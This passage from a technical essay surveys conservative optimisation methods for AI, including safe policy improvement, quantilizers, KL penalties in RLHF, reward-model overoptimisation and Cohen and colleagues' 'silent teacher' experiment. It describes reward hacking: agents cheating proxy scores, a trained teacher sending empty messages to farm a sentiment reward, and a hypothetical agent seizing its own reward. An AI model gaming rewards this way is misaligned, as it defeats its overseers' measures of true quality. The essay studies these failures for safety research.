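Here P is the probability that the backup would interrupt the best policy at some point, γ is the discount on later rewards, and ε is how far training falls short of its own optimum. If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the highest possible total is 100. A backup that would interrupt the best policy in one run out of ten could reduce the total by up to 20 points, plus ε.

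Behaviour that is safe for one person at human speed may not stay safe when a machine copies it. If a careful clerk makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 decisions, a thousand copies that each make a thousand decisions a day would make a hundred such mistakes every day. Identical copies would also all make the same mistake in the same circumstances, whereas human clerks' mistakes vary. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes note in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) that most learning systems are meant to run on many devices at once and can't be corrected quickly, and that in farming or medicine the results of a decision may take years to appear. Speed makes mistakes harder to catch, since a clerk who sends fifty letters a day leaves time for somebody to complain before the next fifty go out. A baseline for a fast system therefore has to cover the volume of work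 as well as its content.

### What the overseer expected

People don't feel affected by traffic they expected, but they do notice a driver who swerves. Measuring impact as departure from expectations therefore fits what people mean by the word quite well. The inaction baseline, by contrast, gives an odd result. If "doing nothing" means that the other drivers never left their garages, the baseline road is always empty, and ordinary traffic counts as a large effect on everyone in it.

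A baseline of what the overseer expects is harder to turn into a penalty. The designer would need to work out how the world would have gone if everything had happened as expected, and the overseer would have to supply a lot of information. The overseer may not even have one definite expectation. For example, someone can be surprised by a friend's behaviour and also think they should have seen it coming.

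People's expectations also describe what a robot will probably do rather than what it should do. An overseer who has watched a robot break three vases will expect it to break a fourth, so the fourth breakage would be part of the baseline. A better route that nobody foresaw would count as a departure from the baseline, even if everyone liked it afterwards. Foresight approval, in which the overseer rewards an action for its expected usefulness, avoids the first problem because it depends on what the overseer thinks would be good.

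### A floor under results

Safe policy improvement, a branch of reinforcement learning, uses the baseline as a floor. The agent may behave quite differently from the baseline, provided that its results are at least as good. Since the agent learns from limited records, nobody can be certain of this, so the usual condition includes a margin ζ (zeta) and a small probability of failure δ (delta):

*P( value of new policy ≥ value of baseline − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ*

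If ζ is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the new policy must have at least a 95 per cent probability of performing no more than 0.1 below the baseline.

Petrik and colleagues studied how to find such a policy when the agent has an imperfect model of the world and knows how large the model's errors can be. Let ξ (xi) be any world compatible with those limits, and let ρ(π, ξ) be the total reward that policy π would earn in it. They look for the policy π that achieves

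*max over π of min over ξ of [ ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(baseline, ξ) ]*

This quantity is called robust baseline regret (with the sign reversed, so that more is better). It compares both policies in the same worst-case world. Earlier tests compared the new policy in its worst world with the baseline in its best, which is so strict that the baseline can fail even when compared with itself. Under the new objective the baseline scores 0, so the best solution is never worse than the baseline. The agent can improve on the baseline where the model is accurate and keep to it where the model is poor.

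The best policy may have to be random. Suppose there are two possible worlds and two possible changes to the baseline. The first change gains 1 point in one world and nothing in the other, and the second change does the reverse. Neither change guarantees an improvement, but tossing a coin to choose between them gains half a point on average in each world.

Finding the exact answer is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every such problem in reasonable time as the problems grow. Petrik's group proved that even finding the worst world for one given policy is NP-hard. The problem becomes manageable if designers know exactly what the baseline's actions lead to, which the group's practical algorithm assumes. Laroche and colleagues object that this is a strong assumption. If the baseline occasionally tries every action, this assumption amounts to trusting the model completely.

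### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche and colleagues replaced this search with a simple rule, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB). The designer picks a threshold N. If the records contain an action fewer than N times in a given situation, the new policy keeps the baseline's probability for that action. It gives all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those recorded at least N times in that situation.

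Suppose a clinic gives each patient with some illness one of four treatments, and N is 20.

| Treatment | Baseline probability | Patients in the records | Estimated value | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 100 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 60 | 7 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.15 | 30 | 5 | 0 |
| D | 0.05 | 10 | 9 | 0.05 |

Treatment D looks best, but only ten patients have had it, so its probability stays at 0.05. The other 0.95 goes to B, and the estimated average rises from 6.3 to 7.1. A learner without the rule would give everybody D and expect an average of 9. If the ten patients were lucky and D's true value is 2, that learner would score 2, the baseline 5.95 and the SPIBB policy 6.75. If D's true value is 9, the SPIBB policy scores 1.9 points less per patient than giving everybody D would, and the clinic would need to treat about 200 more patients to collect the ten extra records of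 D that the rule requires.

A relaxed version of the rule lets the new policy lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it. If D's estimated value were 3, one patient in twenty would still get D under the strict rule, but none would under the relaxed rule. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) notes that only the strict version has a proof of safety, although the relaxed one did better in tests.

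In one of those tests, Laroche and colleagues used a five-by-five board on which the agent sometimes slips in the wrong direction. The baseline scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. They generated 100,000 sets of records and trained a policy on each. Ordinary learning beat the baseline on average, but it fairly often produced a disastrous policy, even from large sets of records, because it relied on actions that appeared in the records only once or twice. With the relaxed rule, even the worst 1 per cent of runs scored higher on average than the baseline.

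The benefit depended on how good the baseline was. In randomly generated worlds with a very good baseline, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst runs. With a poor baseline, ordinary learning was also safe and did better on average than SPIBB, which was too cautious until it had more data.

The case for SPIBB at the thresholds used in practice rests on the experiments, because the proof gives little assurance there. On the five-by-five board, with δ at 0.05 and a top score of 1, the theorem's formula gives a margin ζ of more than 120 points when N is 20. No policy on the board can earn more than 1, so the guarantee rules nothing out. A useful margin would require millions of records of each action on each square.

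The rule also needs the baseline's probabilities, which nobody has for human practice. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves guarantees for a baseline estimated from the records. In its experiments, SPIBB with an estimated baseline usually did about as well as the true baseline. Soft-SPIBB, a later variant that replaces the fixed threshold with a gradual limit, did better than the true baseline on average, but its poorer runs were slightly worse than the baseline's.

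### A budget for experiments

SPIBB learns from old records. A company that learns while it operates needs a different kind of floor, because trying something new can lose money straight away. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a firm whose best engineers have spent years refining its website. The manager suspects that other designs would earn more, but the firm can't afford to lose more than 10 per cent of its revenue at any point. The constraint is

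*reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × what the baseline would have earned so far*

and it has to hold at every step, with α at 0.1 in this case. Anything earned above the required amount is a budget for experiments. If the baseline earns 0.5 a round, each round of it adds 0.05 to the budget, and trying a design that earns nothing uses up 0.45. Nine ordinary rounds therefore pay for one completely failed trial.

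The algorithm of Wu and colleagues makes a pessimistic estimate of the budget before each round. If the budget would stay positive, the algorithm tries the most promising design, and otherwise it uses the baseline. A simpler plan is to build up the budget first and experiment later, but this multiplies the learner's worst-case losses, compared with always using the best design, by a factor that grows as α shrinks. The pessimistic method only adds a separate amount to those losses, and Wu and colleagues proved that no method can avoid such an addition altogether.

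The constraint allows a disastrous round if the earlier ones were profitable enough. That may be acceptable for revenue, but past profits don't make up for an injury. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter constraint, which requires the expected reward in every round to be at least 1 − α times the baseline's. The firm could then try a design only if it knew beforehand that the design would earn at least 0.45, however much it had saved.

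### When the results are mismeasured

Unlike a deviation penalty, a floor does not penalise a policy for improving on the baseline. In the clinic, the SPIBB policy raises the use of treatment B from 30 to 95 per cent of patients and incurs no penalty. A KL penalty with a strength of 1 would subtract about 1.1 points, more than the 0.8 points the change gains. SPIBB restricts changes only where there are few records, and the restriction disappears as more records accumulate.

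All these methods assume that the recorded rewards measure what people care about. Petrik and colleagues assume that the true reward is known, and they call the extension to an estimated reward straightforward. That is fair if the estimates are just noisy, because more data will bring them closer to the truth. But more data doesn't help if the reward is a proxy. If the clinic scores treatments by how soon patients leave hospital, and treatment B scores high because its patients are sent home too early, another thousand records would only confirm the high score.

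The cleaning robot has the same problem. If it cleans only the attic, it does better than the human cleaner on the proxy but worse in true reward, so a floor set by the proxy would allow this. A penalty for departing from the cleaner's behaviour can prevent it, because the size of the departure doesn't depend on the proxy. A floor works better when results are easy to measure, as with revenue, while a deviation penalty is more useful when nobody fully trusts the score.

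### Handing control back to the human

Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a floor that depends on the user's judgement of results. It builds on her earlier work on delegative reinforcement learning, in which an agent can pass a decision to a human adviser. MIRI's *New paper* (2019) explains that most guarantees about learning assume either that the agent can start again after each attempt or that the environment contains no traps (mistakes that can't be undone). Kosoy proved a guarantee that needs neither assumption, because her agent can occasionally delegate instead of finding the traps by trial and error.

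The "Hippocratic principle", proposed in 2021, takes an agent that always delegates to the user as its baseline. It requires that an AI not make things worse, by the user's own expectations, than if the user handled them alone. In each possible world, the shortfall is the amount by which the user alone would do better than the AI, or 0 if the AI does better. The average shortfall over all worlds must stay below a small bound, whenever it is measured. Gains in one world therefore don't cancel losses in another. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, and the AI does 10 points better than the user alone in one and 2 points worse in the other. The AI does 4 points better on average, but the average shortfall is 1.

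An agent that always delegates meets this condition trivially. To do better, Kosoy suggested that the user regularly report how likely they are to succeed or fail, and how soon. The agent then makes a short series of moves that the user might have made, chosen to improve the user's forecast, and repeats this from the new position. Without the restriction to such moves, the agent could improve the forecast by manipulating the user. Kosoy accepts that this agent would perform less well than an unrestricted one, and considers the loss necessary for safety.

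For a moving car, handing the wheel back to the passenger is a more sensible baseline than idleness, which would mean letting go of it. This doesn't help much if the passenger is asleep or hasn't driven for years. A commenter under *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* pointed out that the scheme needs people whose forecasts are well calibrated, so that they succeed about 70 per cent of the time when they say 70 per cent. Kosoy defends relying on the user's beliefs by arguing that the user has nothing else to go on when deciding whether to run the AI. If the principle holds, running it looks at least as good to that user as continuing to work on other designs.

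### Harm to individuals, and catastrophe

A policy can beat the baseline on average but leave many people worse off. Li and colleagues give an example with four patients who receive either surgery or medication at each of two points. Surgery both times produces the highest total outcome, 30, but in half the cases the patient would have done better with medication. Surgery followed by medication produces 29 and harms patients in only a quarter of cases.

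The harm rate is the probability that a person does worse under the chosen action than they would have under a reference action. In the policy-relative version, the reference action is the one a baseline policy would have chosen. Training subtracts the harm rate, multiplied by a strength β, from the outcome. Unlike a plain deviation penalty, this does not penalise a departure from the baseline that is better for everyone.

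The harm rate is hard to estimate because nobody sees both outcomes for the same patient. Suppose surgery is 1 point better than medication on average, and each treatment's outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. If a patient's two possible outcomes are unrelated, surgery harms about 36 per cent of patients. If their correlation is 0.9, it harms about 13 per cent. The records fit both figures equally well, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of correlations.

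In their HIV data, where the reference was one fixed drug combination, the policy that ignored harm had a harm rate of 0.27. With β at 5 and unrelated outcomes, the harm rate fell by about 70 per cent, to 0.08, and the outcome fell by about 16 per cent, from 6.06 to 5.11. Historical treatment, as the researchers approximated it, had the highest harm rate, at 0.38.

Marklund and colleagues are concerned with much larger losses. They measure these between baseline value and their lower reference point, orthogonal value, which stands for events unrelated to what people want. They call a performance V η-catastrophic (η is the Greek letter eta) if

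*V ≤ baseline value − η × (baseline value − orthogonal value)*

Here η is a number from 0 to 1. On their grid world's scale from 7.8 down to 0, an agent that scores 0.78 has lost nine-tenths of the difference between the two, so its performance counts as catastrophic at η = 0.9.

The definition could have measured catastrophe against the worst possible outcome, but only a malicious agent would aim for that, and the usual worry is about an agent that does damage while pursuing some other goal. The building game Minecraft illustrates the difference. Suppose a player has spent years building a city in a world of a billion cells, each of which can hold one of 440 kinds of block. A random arrangement of blocks would almost certainly contain no buildings, which would be a catastrophe for the player. But a player with a phobia of spiders would find it far worse if every building looked like a giant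 spider. The definition is meant for theorems about which kinds of AI development risk catastrophe. It can't be used as a training penalty, because calculating V requires the true reward.

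## What does staying close to a trusted policy guarantee?

A deviation penalty avoids this difficulty because calculating an agent's distance from a baseline requires only action probabilities. But a small distance is useful only if it implies something about true reward. How much it implies depends on how designers measure the distance and on whether the baseline is the trusted policy itself or a learned copy.

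### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer in 2015. The designer takes a baseline distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one, and ranks the actions by proxy reward. The agent then picks at random from the top fraction q of the baseline. When q is 1, the agent copies the baseline. As q shrinks towards 0, it approaches the highest-scoring action the baseline takes.

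The guarantee follows in two steps. Let D(a) be the baseline's probability of action a, and Q(a) the quantilizer's. Within the top fraction, the quantilizer keeps the baseline's relative frequencies and scales them up until they add to 1, which multiplies each by 1/q. It drops everything else. So Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which can be any number from zero up and which nobody needs to know. Then

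*expected harm = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a) = baseline's expected harm / q*

If q is 0.01 and the baseline causes a disaster once in a million decisions, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000. It reaches that limit if all the disastrous actions fall in the top 1 per cent, which is quite possible if they are shortcuts that score high on the proxy. If disasters are unrelated to the score, the rate stays at about one in a million.

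No other method achieves more proxy reward than a quantilizer with the same guarantee. If an agent made some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the baseline, and all the harm came from that action, the agent would break the bound. An agent within this limit gets the most proxy reward by making the highest-scoring actions 1/q times as likely and dropping the rest, which is what a quantilizer does. MIRI adds that a quantilizer is unlikely to hand its task to a maximiser if the baseline almost never does so. An agent that only aims for a good enough score lacks this protection, because building a maximiser is an effective way to reach that score.

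The proof assumes that hidden effects are only ever harmful. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined what happens without that assumption. He splits true reward into the proxy and a hidden part, and calls k the most that the baseline loses on average through the hidden part. If the hidden part is never positive,

*quantilizer's true reward ≥ quantilizer's proxy reward − k/q*

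With k at 0.02, the hidden loss could reach 0.2 points when q is 0.1 and 2 points when q is 0.01. Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 improves the guarantee only if it raises the proxy reward by more than 1.8 points. *When to use quantilization* concludes that for many rewards, copying the baseline gives the best guarantee.

Now suppose that half of the baseline's actions have a hidden benefit of 100 points and the other half a hidden harm of 100. The baseline loses nothing on average. But a quantilizer ranks actions only by the proxy, so it might keep just the harmful half and lose 100 points every time. Carey proved that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* treats this as the right assumption for a fully general, autonomous task, because ordinary actions can have large and complicated effects later.

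Repeated decisions also weaken the bound. A chatbot that quantilizes each word with q at 0.5 makes no word more than twice as likely as before, but it can make a particular harmful sentence of 20 words 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely. Applying the same q once, to whole sentences, would keep the factor at 2. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to problems with many steps and gives an efficient algorithm, assuming that the costs of different steps are independent. The harmful sentence violates that assumption because its harm depends on how the words combine.

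Carey's 2019 experiments gave mixed results. He trained imitators and quantilizers on people's recorded play in three simulated tasks where an agent could score well by cheating. In one, a hopping robot earned its score for leaning forward, though the designer wanted it to travel. Agents trained only to maximise the score cheated in all three tasks, and the quantilizers beat them on true reward. But only the quantilizer with q at 0.01 on the hopping task did substantially better than plain imitation. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car up a hill and at video pinball, and pinball was the only task where the theory gave a guarantee.

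### The best policy under a KL penalty

Developers of language models usually rely on a KL penalty instead. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to maximise the reward model's score minus β times the KL divergence from the baseline. The reward model was trained on text much like the baseline's, so the penalty is meant to keep the language model producing text on which the reward model's errors are small.

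The policy that maximises this objective has a simple form. Write π₀(a) for the baseline's probability of answer a, r(a) for its proxy reward, and π(a) for the probability under the policy in training. The objective is

*F(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π(a) log[π(a)/π₀(a)]*

Now define a new policy by reweighting the baseline:

*π\*(a) = π₀(a) × exp(r(a)/β) / Z*

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(a) = β log[π\*(a)/π₀(a)] + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels the baseline and leaves

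*F(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π from π\*)*

The first term doesn't depend on π. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so F is highest when π equals π\*. In practice, training only approximates π\*.

The formula shows how quickly a penalty can stop protecting against a rare bad answer. Suppose a chatbot can give an honest answer with a proxy reward of 1 or a convincing made-up answer with a proxy reward of 5, and the baseline makes one up once in 10,000 times. The 4-point advantage multiplies the odds of a made-up answer by exp(4/β).

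| β | Odds multiplied by | Probability of inventing |
|---|---|---|
| no training | 1 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 55 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 2,981 | 23% |
| 0.25 | 8.9 million | 99.9% |

An answer that the baseline never gives stays at probability zero whatever β is. If the proxy reward has a fixed range, no answer can become more than exp(range/β) times as likely as it was under the baseline, a limit like the quantilizer's. If the reward has no upper limit, this factor can be arbitrarily large.

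A limit on KL divergence guarantees much less than a quantilizer does. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 has a divergence of log 100, or 4.6, because every action it takes is 100 times as likely as under the trusted policy. Another policy with the same divergence could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million action to about 38 per cent. This is possible because KL divergence limits only the average logarithm of the change in probability, not the change for each action.

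### Overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward changes as a language model moves away from its baseline. Human ratings were too expensive for this, so they used a large reward model's score instead and called it the "gold" reward. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons between answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of them. Then they optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

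They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows slowly. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed these curves:

*best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)*

*reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)*

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β isn't the penalty strength). Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is gone at twice that d, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, it is gone at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The researchers fitted the best-of-n formula to data with n up to 1,000 and then used it to successfully predict results for n up to 60,000.

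Larger reward models and more comparisons made the proxies more robust, although below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. At any given distance from the baseline, models trained with the KL penalty had no measurably higher gold reward than models trained without it, and the penalty's effect was like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so a KL limit that suits one method may be wrong for another.

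These experiments used models that are long out of date, but later work found curves of the same shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments as the gold reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats the 2022 curves as the closest earlier evidence, and notes that they include no explicit law for the effect of the amount of preference data.

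Random error in the proxy doesn't necessarily make true reward fall. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent, bell-shaped noise, true reward would keep rising with the proxy, but more slowly. If the true reward and the noise varied equally, each extra point of proxy reward would bring half a point of true reward. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured therefore needs another explanation, such as a different kind of error.

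### When the proxy has extreme errors

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the harm from optimising a measure depends critically on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. Kwa and colleagues worked out what this means for a KL penalty. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, so that extreme values are rare but not vanishingly rare.

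Their first theorem is that if the baseline's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any target average reward, some policy reaches it with a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. The policy does this by very occasionally earning an enormous reward. Suppose the baseline exceeds a reward of t with probability 1/t². A policy that raises this probability to 10/t, and otherwise matches the baseline, gains at least about 10 points on average. If t is a million, the probability rises from one in a trillion to one in 100,000, and the KL divergence is only about 0.00015. A larger t makes the divergence even smaller.

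If the chance of exceeding t falls exponentially, as exp(−t), the trick stops working. With t at 1,000, gaining the same 10 points requires a KL divergence of about 10, and a larger t doesn't reduce the divergence needed.

When the extreme rewards are errors, a policy can therefore have a huge proxy reward, almost no KL divergence and no more true reward than the baseline. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. But they also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward, and true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the true reward of the best policy grow without limit.

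The researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models of the time, one small and one medium-sized. On 16,000 answers from a chat model, the medium model's scores were roughly bell-shaped. An automated search for strings with high scores also found little to exploit. A policy that used the best such string 1 per cent of the time would have had a KL divergence of about 13 and gained less than 0.03 points. They took this as evidence of light-tailed errors, though a light-tailed score doesn't strictly imply a light-tailed error.

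If those reward models are typical, heavy tails probably don't explain the falling curves of 2022. A more likely explanation is that errors and true quality aren't independent, as when an answer becomes more persuasive by becoming less accurate. Kwa and colleagues say independence seems to fail in practice. They also acknowledge that their catastrophic policies are only some of the high-scoring ones, and that training may not find them. But the theorem shows that a small KL divergence isn't a guarantee by itself. A designer who wants a guarantee also has to limit the reward or know something about its errors.

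### Distance between actions and distance between outcomes

A penalty on action probabilities can also be small even when the learner's actions lead somewhere very different from the baseline's. For example, a warehouse robot starts each 1,000-step shift at a gate. The baseline goes out into the street in one shift out of 100. The learner goes out every time, then moves exactly as the baseline would there. Their action probabilities differ only at the first step, so the total KL divergence is 4.6, or less than 0.005 per step. Yet the learner spends nearly all its time in the street, compared with 1 per cent for the baseline.

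Laidlaw and colleagues propose comparing occupancy measures instead. An occupancy measure gives the share of time that an agent spends in each situation taking each action, with later steps counting for less. They also replace KL divergence with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. If μ is the learner's occupancy and μ₀ the baseline's,

*χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ₀(s, a) − 1*

Squaring heavily penalizes large increases in the probability of rare events. Raising a one-in-a-million event to 38 per cent gives a KL divergence of 4.6 but a χ² divergence of about 144,000. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 has a χ² divergence of only 99. The heavy-tail trick is also penalized, because in the example above its χ² divergence stays at about 100 however large t is.

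Laidlaw and colleagues show that if proxy and true reward have a positive correlation r under the baseline, the proxy reward minus a χ² penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. A bound of this kind takes only a few lines to derive. Shift and scale both rewards so that under the baseline each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus a remainder, and this remainder has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 − r². By a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz), moving from the baseline to the learner can change the average remainder by at most √((1 − r²) χ²). Therefore

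*gain in true reward ≥ [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) χ²)] / r*

Suppose the learner gains 0.45 on the proxy at a χ² divergence of 0.25. If r is 0.8, its true reward is at least 0.19 standard deviations above the baseline's. If r is 0.3, the bound is −0.09, so the learner may have done slightly worse than the baseline. The designer needs a stronger penalty when the proxy is poor, but measuring r requires at least a sample of true rewards, such as careful human ratings of the baseline's behaviour.

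In experiments from 2024, the researchers estimated the divergence with a second neural network trained to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the baseline's. Penalising occupancy produced higher true reward than penalising action probabilities in all their test environments. In some environments, they could hardly find an action penalty that prevented hacking and left room for real improvement. The χ² version was less sensitive to penalty strength than the KL version and often achieved more true reward. These tests are fairly small, and the accuracy of the estimated divergence depends on the second network. Still, when an agent's surroundings respond to its actions, the results favour measuring distance by where the agent ends up.

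### Close to the copy, far from the person

So far the baseline has been the trusted policy itself. In most real systems, though, it is a model trained to imitate people, and Cohen and colleagues argue that the guarantee then fails even when the learner stays within the KL limit.

The first argument is a counterexample in which two policies are both close to a third, as measured by KL divergence, but infinitely far from each other. Suppose people never press a certain button, and a model that imitates them presses it 1 per cent of the time because it is slightly uncertain whether they would. An agent identical to this model has a KL divergence of 0 from it, and the people's divergence from the model is only about 0.01. But the agent's divergence from the people is infinite, because it sometimes presses a button that they never press.

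Training an imitator makes the wrong one of these distances small. It penalises a model heavily for failing to predict what people do, but only slightly for giving some probability to what they never do. A safeguard should penalise the second error more heavily, because an agent seeking reward can find the actions people never take and take them often. A quantilizer whose baseline is a learned copy has the same weakness, because its bound is a multiple of the harm the copy would do, which may be greater than the harm people would do.

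The second argument concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers many hypotheses about how people behave, gives each a starting weight, and raises the weights of those that predict the recorded actions well. Cohen and colleagues use Solomonoff induction, where the hypotheses are all the computer programs that could generate the behaviour. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simple hypotheses start with most of the weight. No real machine can run this method in full, but it is a standard model of very careful and open-minded prediction.

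Their Theorem 1 is about what happens after an event E that has never occurred before. For any reward short of the maximum, there is a policy that earns more than that reward and whose KL divergence from the imitator, over the rest of its life, is at most Δ bits, where

*Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ) + d*

K is the length of the shortest program that computes something. U is the agent's reward function, v is the target reward, and ξ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant d covers a few fixed pieces of code, such as a search procedure. The third term is the hardest to interpret, but a convenient choice of target can keep it small. None of the terms depends on how decent the imitated people are.

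The proof pairs every hypothesis with a twin that predicts the same behaviour until E occurs and reward-maximising behaviour from then on. The twin's program is at most Δ bits longer, so its starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. No recorded data can separate the two, because they make the same predictions until E. When E occurs, at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the imitator's total weight is therefore on hypotheses that people will now start to maximise reward. If Δ is 20, the share is about one in a million. An agent that adopts the maximising policy then incurs a one-off divergence of at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats (the natural-logarithm units used so far), and practically none after that. It can also copy the imitator until something new happens, which uses none of its KL budget, and then use the whole budget at once.

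More training data hardly helps. The amount of data doesn't appear in the bound, and it matters only because simple events gradually stop being new. But some very large numbers, such as 10^100, have very short descriptions, so there is always a future moment that can be described simply. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

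Another measure of distance wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, and total variation distance does worse. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. With a limit on that distance, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the proxy, even if the baseline copies the trusted policy perfectly.

The theorem shows that a dangerous policy exists within the KL limit, but not that ordinary training would find it. This matters only if near-maximal proxy reward is bad, for example if the agent could get that much reward only by seizing control of its own reward. Current language models are also not Solomonoff inductors. The argument would be much weaker if real imitators gave practically no probability to simple behaviour that people never show, so the researchers tested how real imitators treat such behaviour.

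### The silent teacher

In the experiment, a language model played a teacher in a written conversation with a student. Mixtral, an open model from before 2025, wrote the student's replies and was also the teacher's baseline. After each reply, a second program scored how positive the student sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the teacher's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

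The researchers found that the usual fixed penalty, when weak, stopped restraining the agent as soon as it found a high-scoring trick, and when strong, kept the agent from learning anything. They therefore built a network that could not exceed a KL budget for the whole conversation, which was 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others. They trained four teachers with the 10-nat budget, discarding one that had learned too little, and three with the 20-nat budget.

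The teachers learned to send empty messages, which tended to draw empty replies from the student. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and it took up almost no space, so the teacher could collect many of them in one conversation. Most of the KL divergence came at the beginning. Once the conversation contained a few blank turns, the baseline itself was likely to produce more, so continuing added very little divergence. With a KL limit of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in still more replies.

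GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations. The figures give how often it preferred the first teacher in each pair:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat teacher against baseline | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat teacher against baseline | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20-nat teacher against 10-nat teacher | 17.7% | 14.3% |

Roughly speaking, a budget of 10 nats lets an agent make a habit of something the baseline does once in 22,000 conversations (e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026). Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one teacher in 22,000 would keep answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the trained teacher was further from real people than from the model that imitates them, as the counterexample predicts.

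The researchers also doubled the length of the conversations without raising the total budget, so the average divergence per token fell. The teacher's blank messages stayed about as frequent with the smaller budget and became more frequent with the larger one, because more of the conversation came after the switch. The average per token can therefore fall while the agent's behaviour gets worse, so the researchers recommend that developers watch the total divergence.

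The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that training can lead a real language model to simple behaviour that people would hardly ever show, with little divergence from the original model. It doesn't show that near-optimal policies are generally simple, which the theorem also requires. A condescending silence is also far from a catastrophe, and the judge was another language model, now obsolete. But the worry is more than theoretical, because the 20-nat teacher lost nearly nine comparisons in ten.

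### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to keep the KL limit but change the baseline to a pessimistic imitator, which comes from earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda. The imitator ranks its hypotheses about people by their current weight. It treats a hypothesis as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it.

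Suppose three hypotheses have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and α is 0.2. The first passes easily. The second passes because 0.3 is more than 0.2 × 0.9, and the third fails because 0.1 is less than 0.2 × 1. The two that remain disagree about what a person would do:

| Action | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Forward the message | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
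| Delete the message | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | 0.2 |

The lowest probabilities add up to only 0.8, so the imitator asks a person what to do the other 20 per cent of the time. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the hypotheses and give deletion a probability of at least 3 per cent, which a reward-seeking agent could then amplify.

The guarantee depends on the imitator keeping the true hypothesis, which describes how the person behaves. If that hypothesis starts with weight w and α is less than δ × w, the imitator keeps it at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it does, its probability for any action is never higher than the person's own. An agent's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so a limit on the first also limits the second. Unlike ordinary imitation, this prevents an agent within a finite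 KL budget from taking any action the person would never take, because the imitator gives such actions zero probability.

The guarantee can require a lot of human attention. If the true hypothesis starts with a weight of one in a million and δ is 0.01, α has to be below one in 100 million. The imitator then keeps a great many hypotheses, and the more their predictions differ, the more often it requests help. In an extreme case, the predictions have nothing in common and the imitator can't act at all. The earlier work proved that the cubes of the probabilities of requesting help add up to a finite number over all time, so requests must become rarer, but their total number may still be unlimited. For instance, a probability that fell as t^(−0.4) would satisfy the theorem and still produce about 6,600 requests in the first million decisions.

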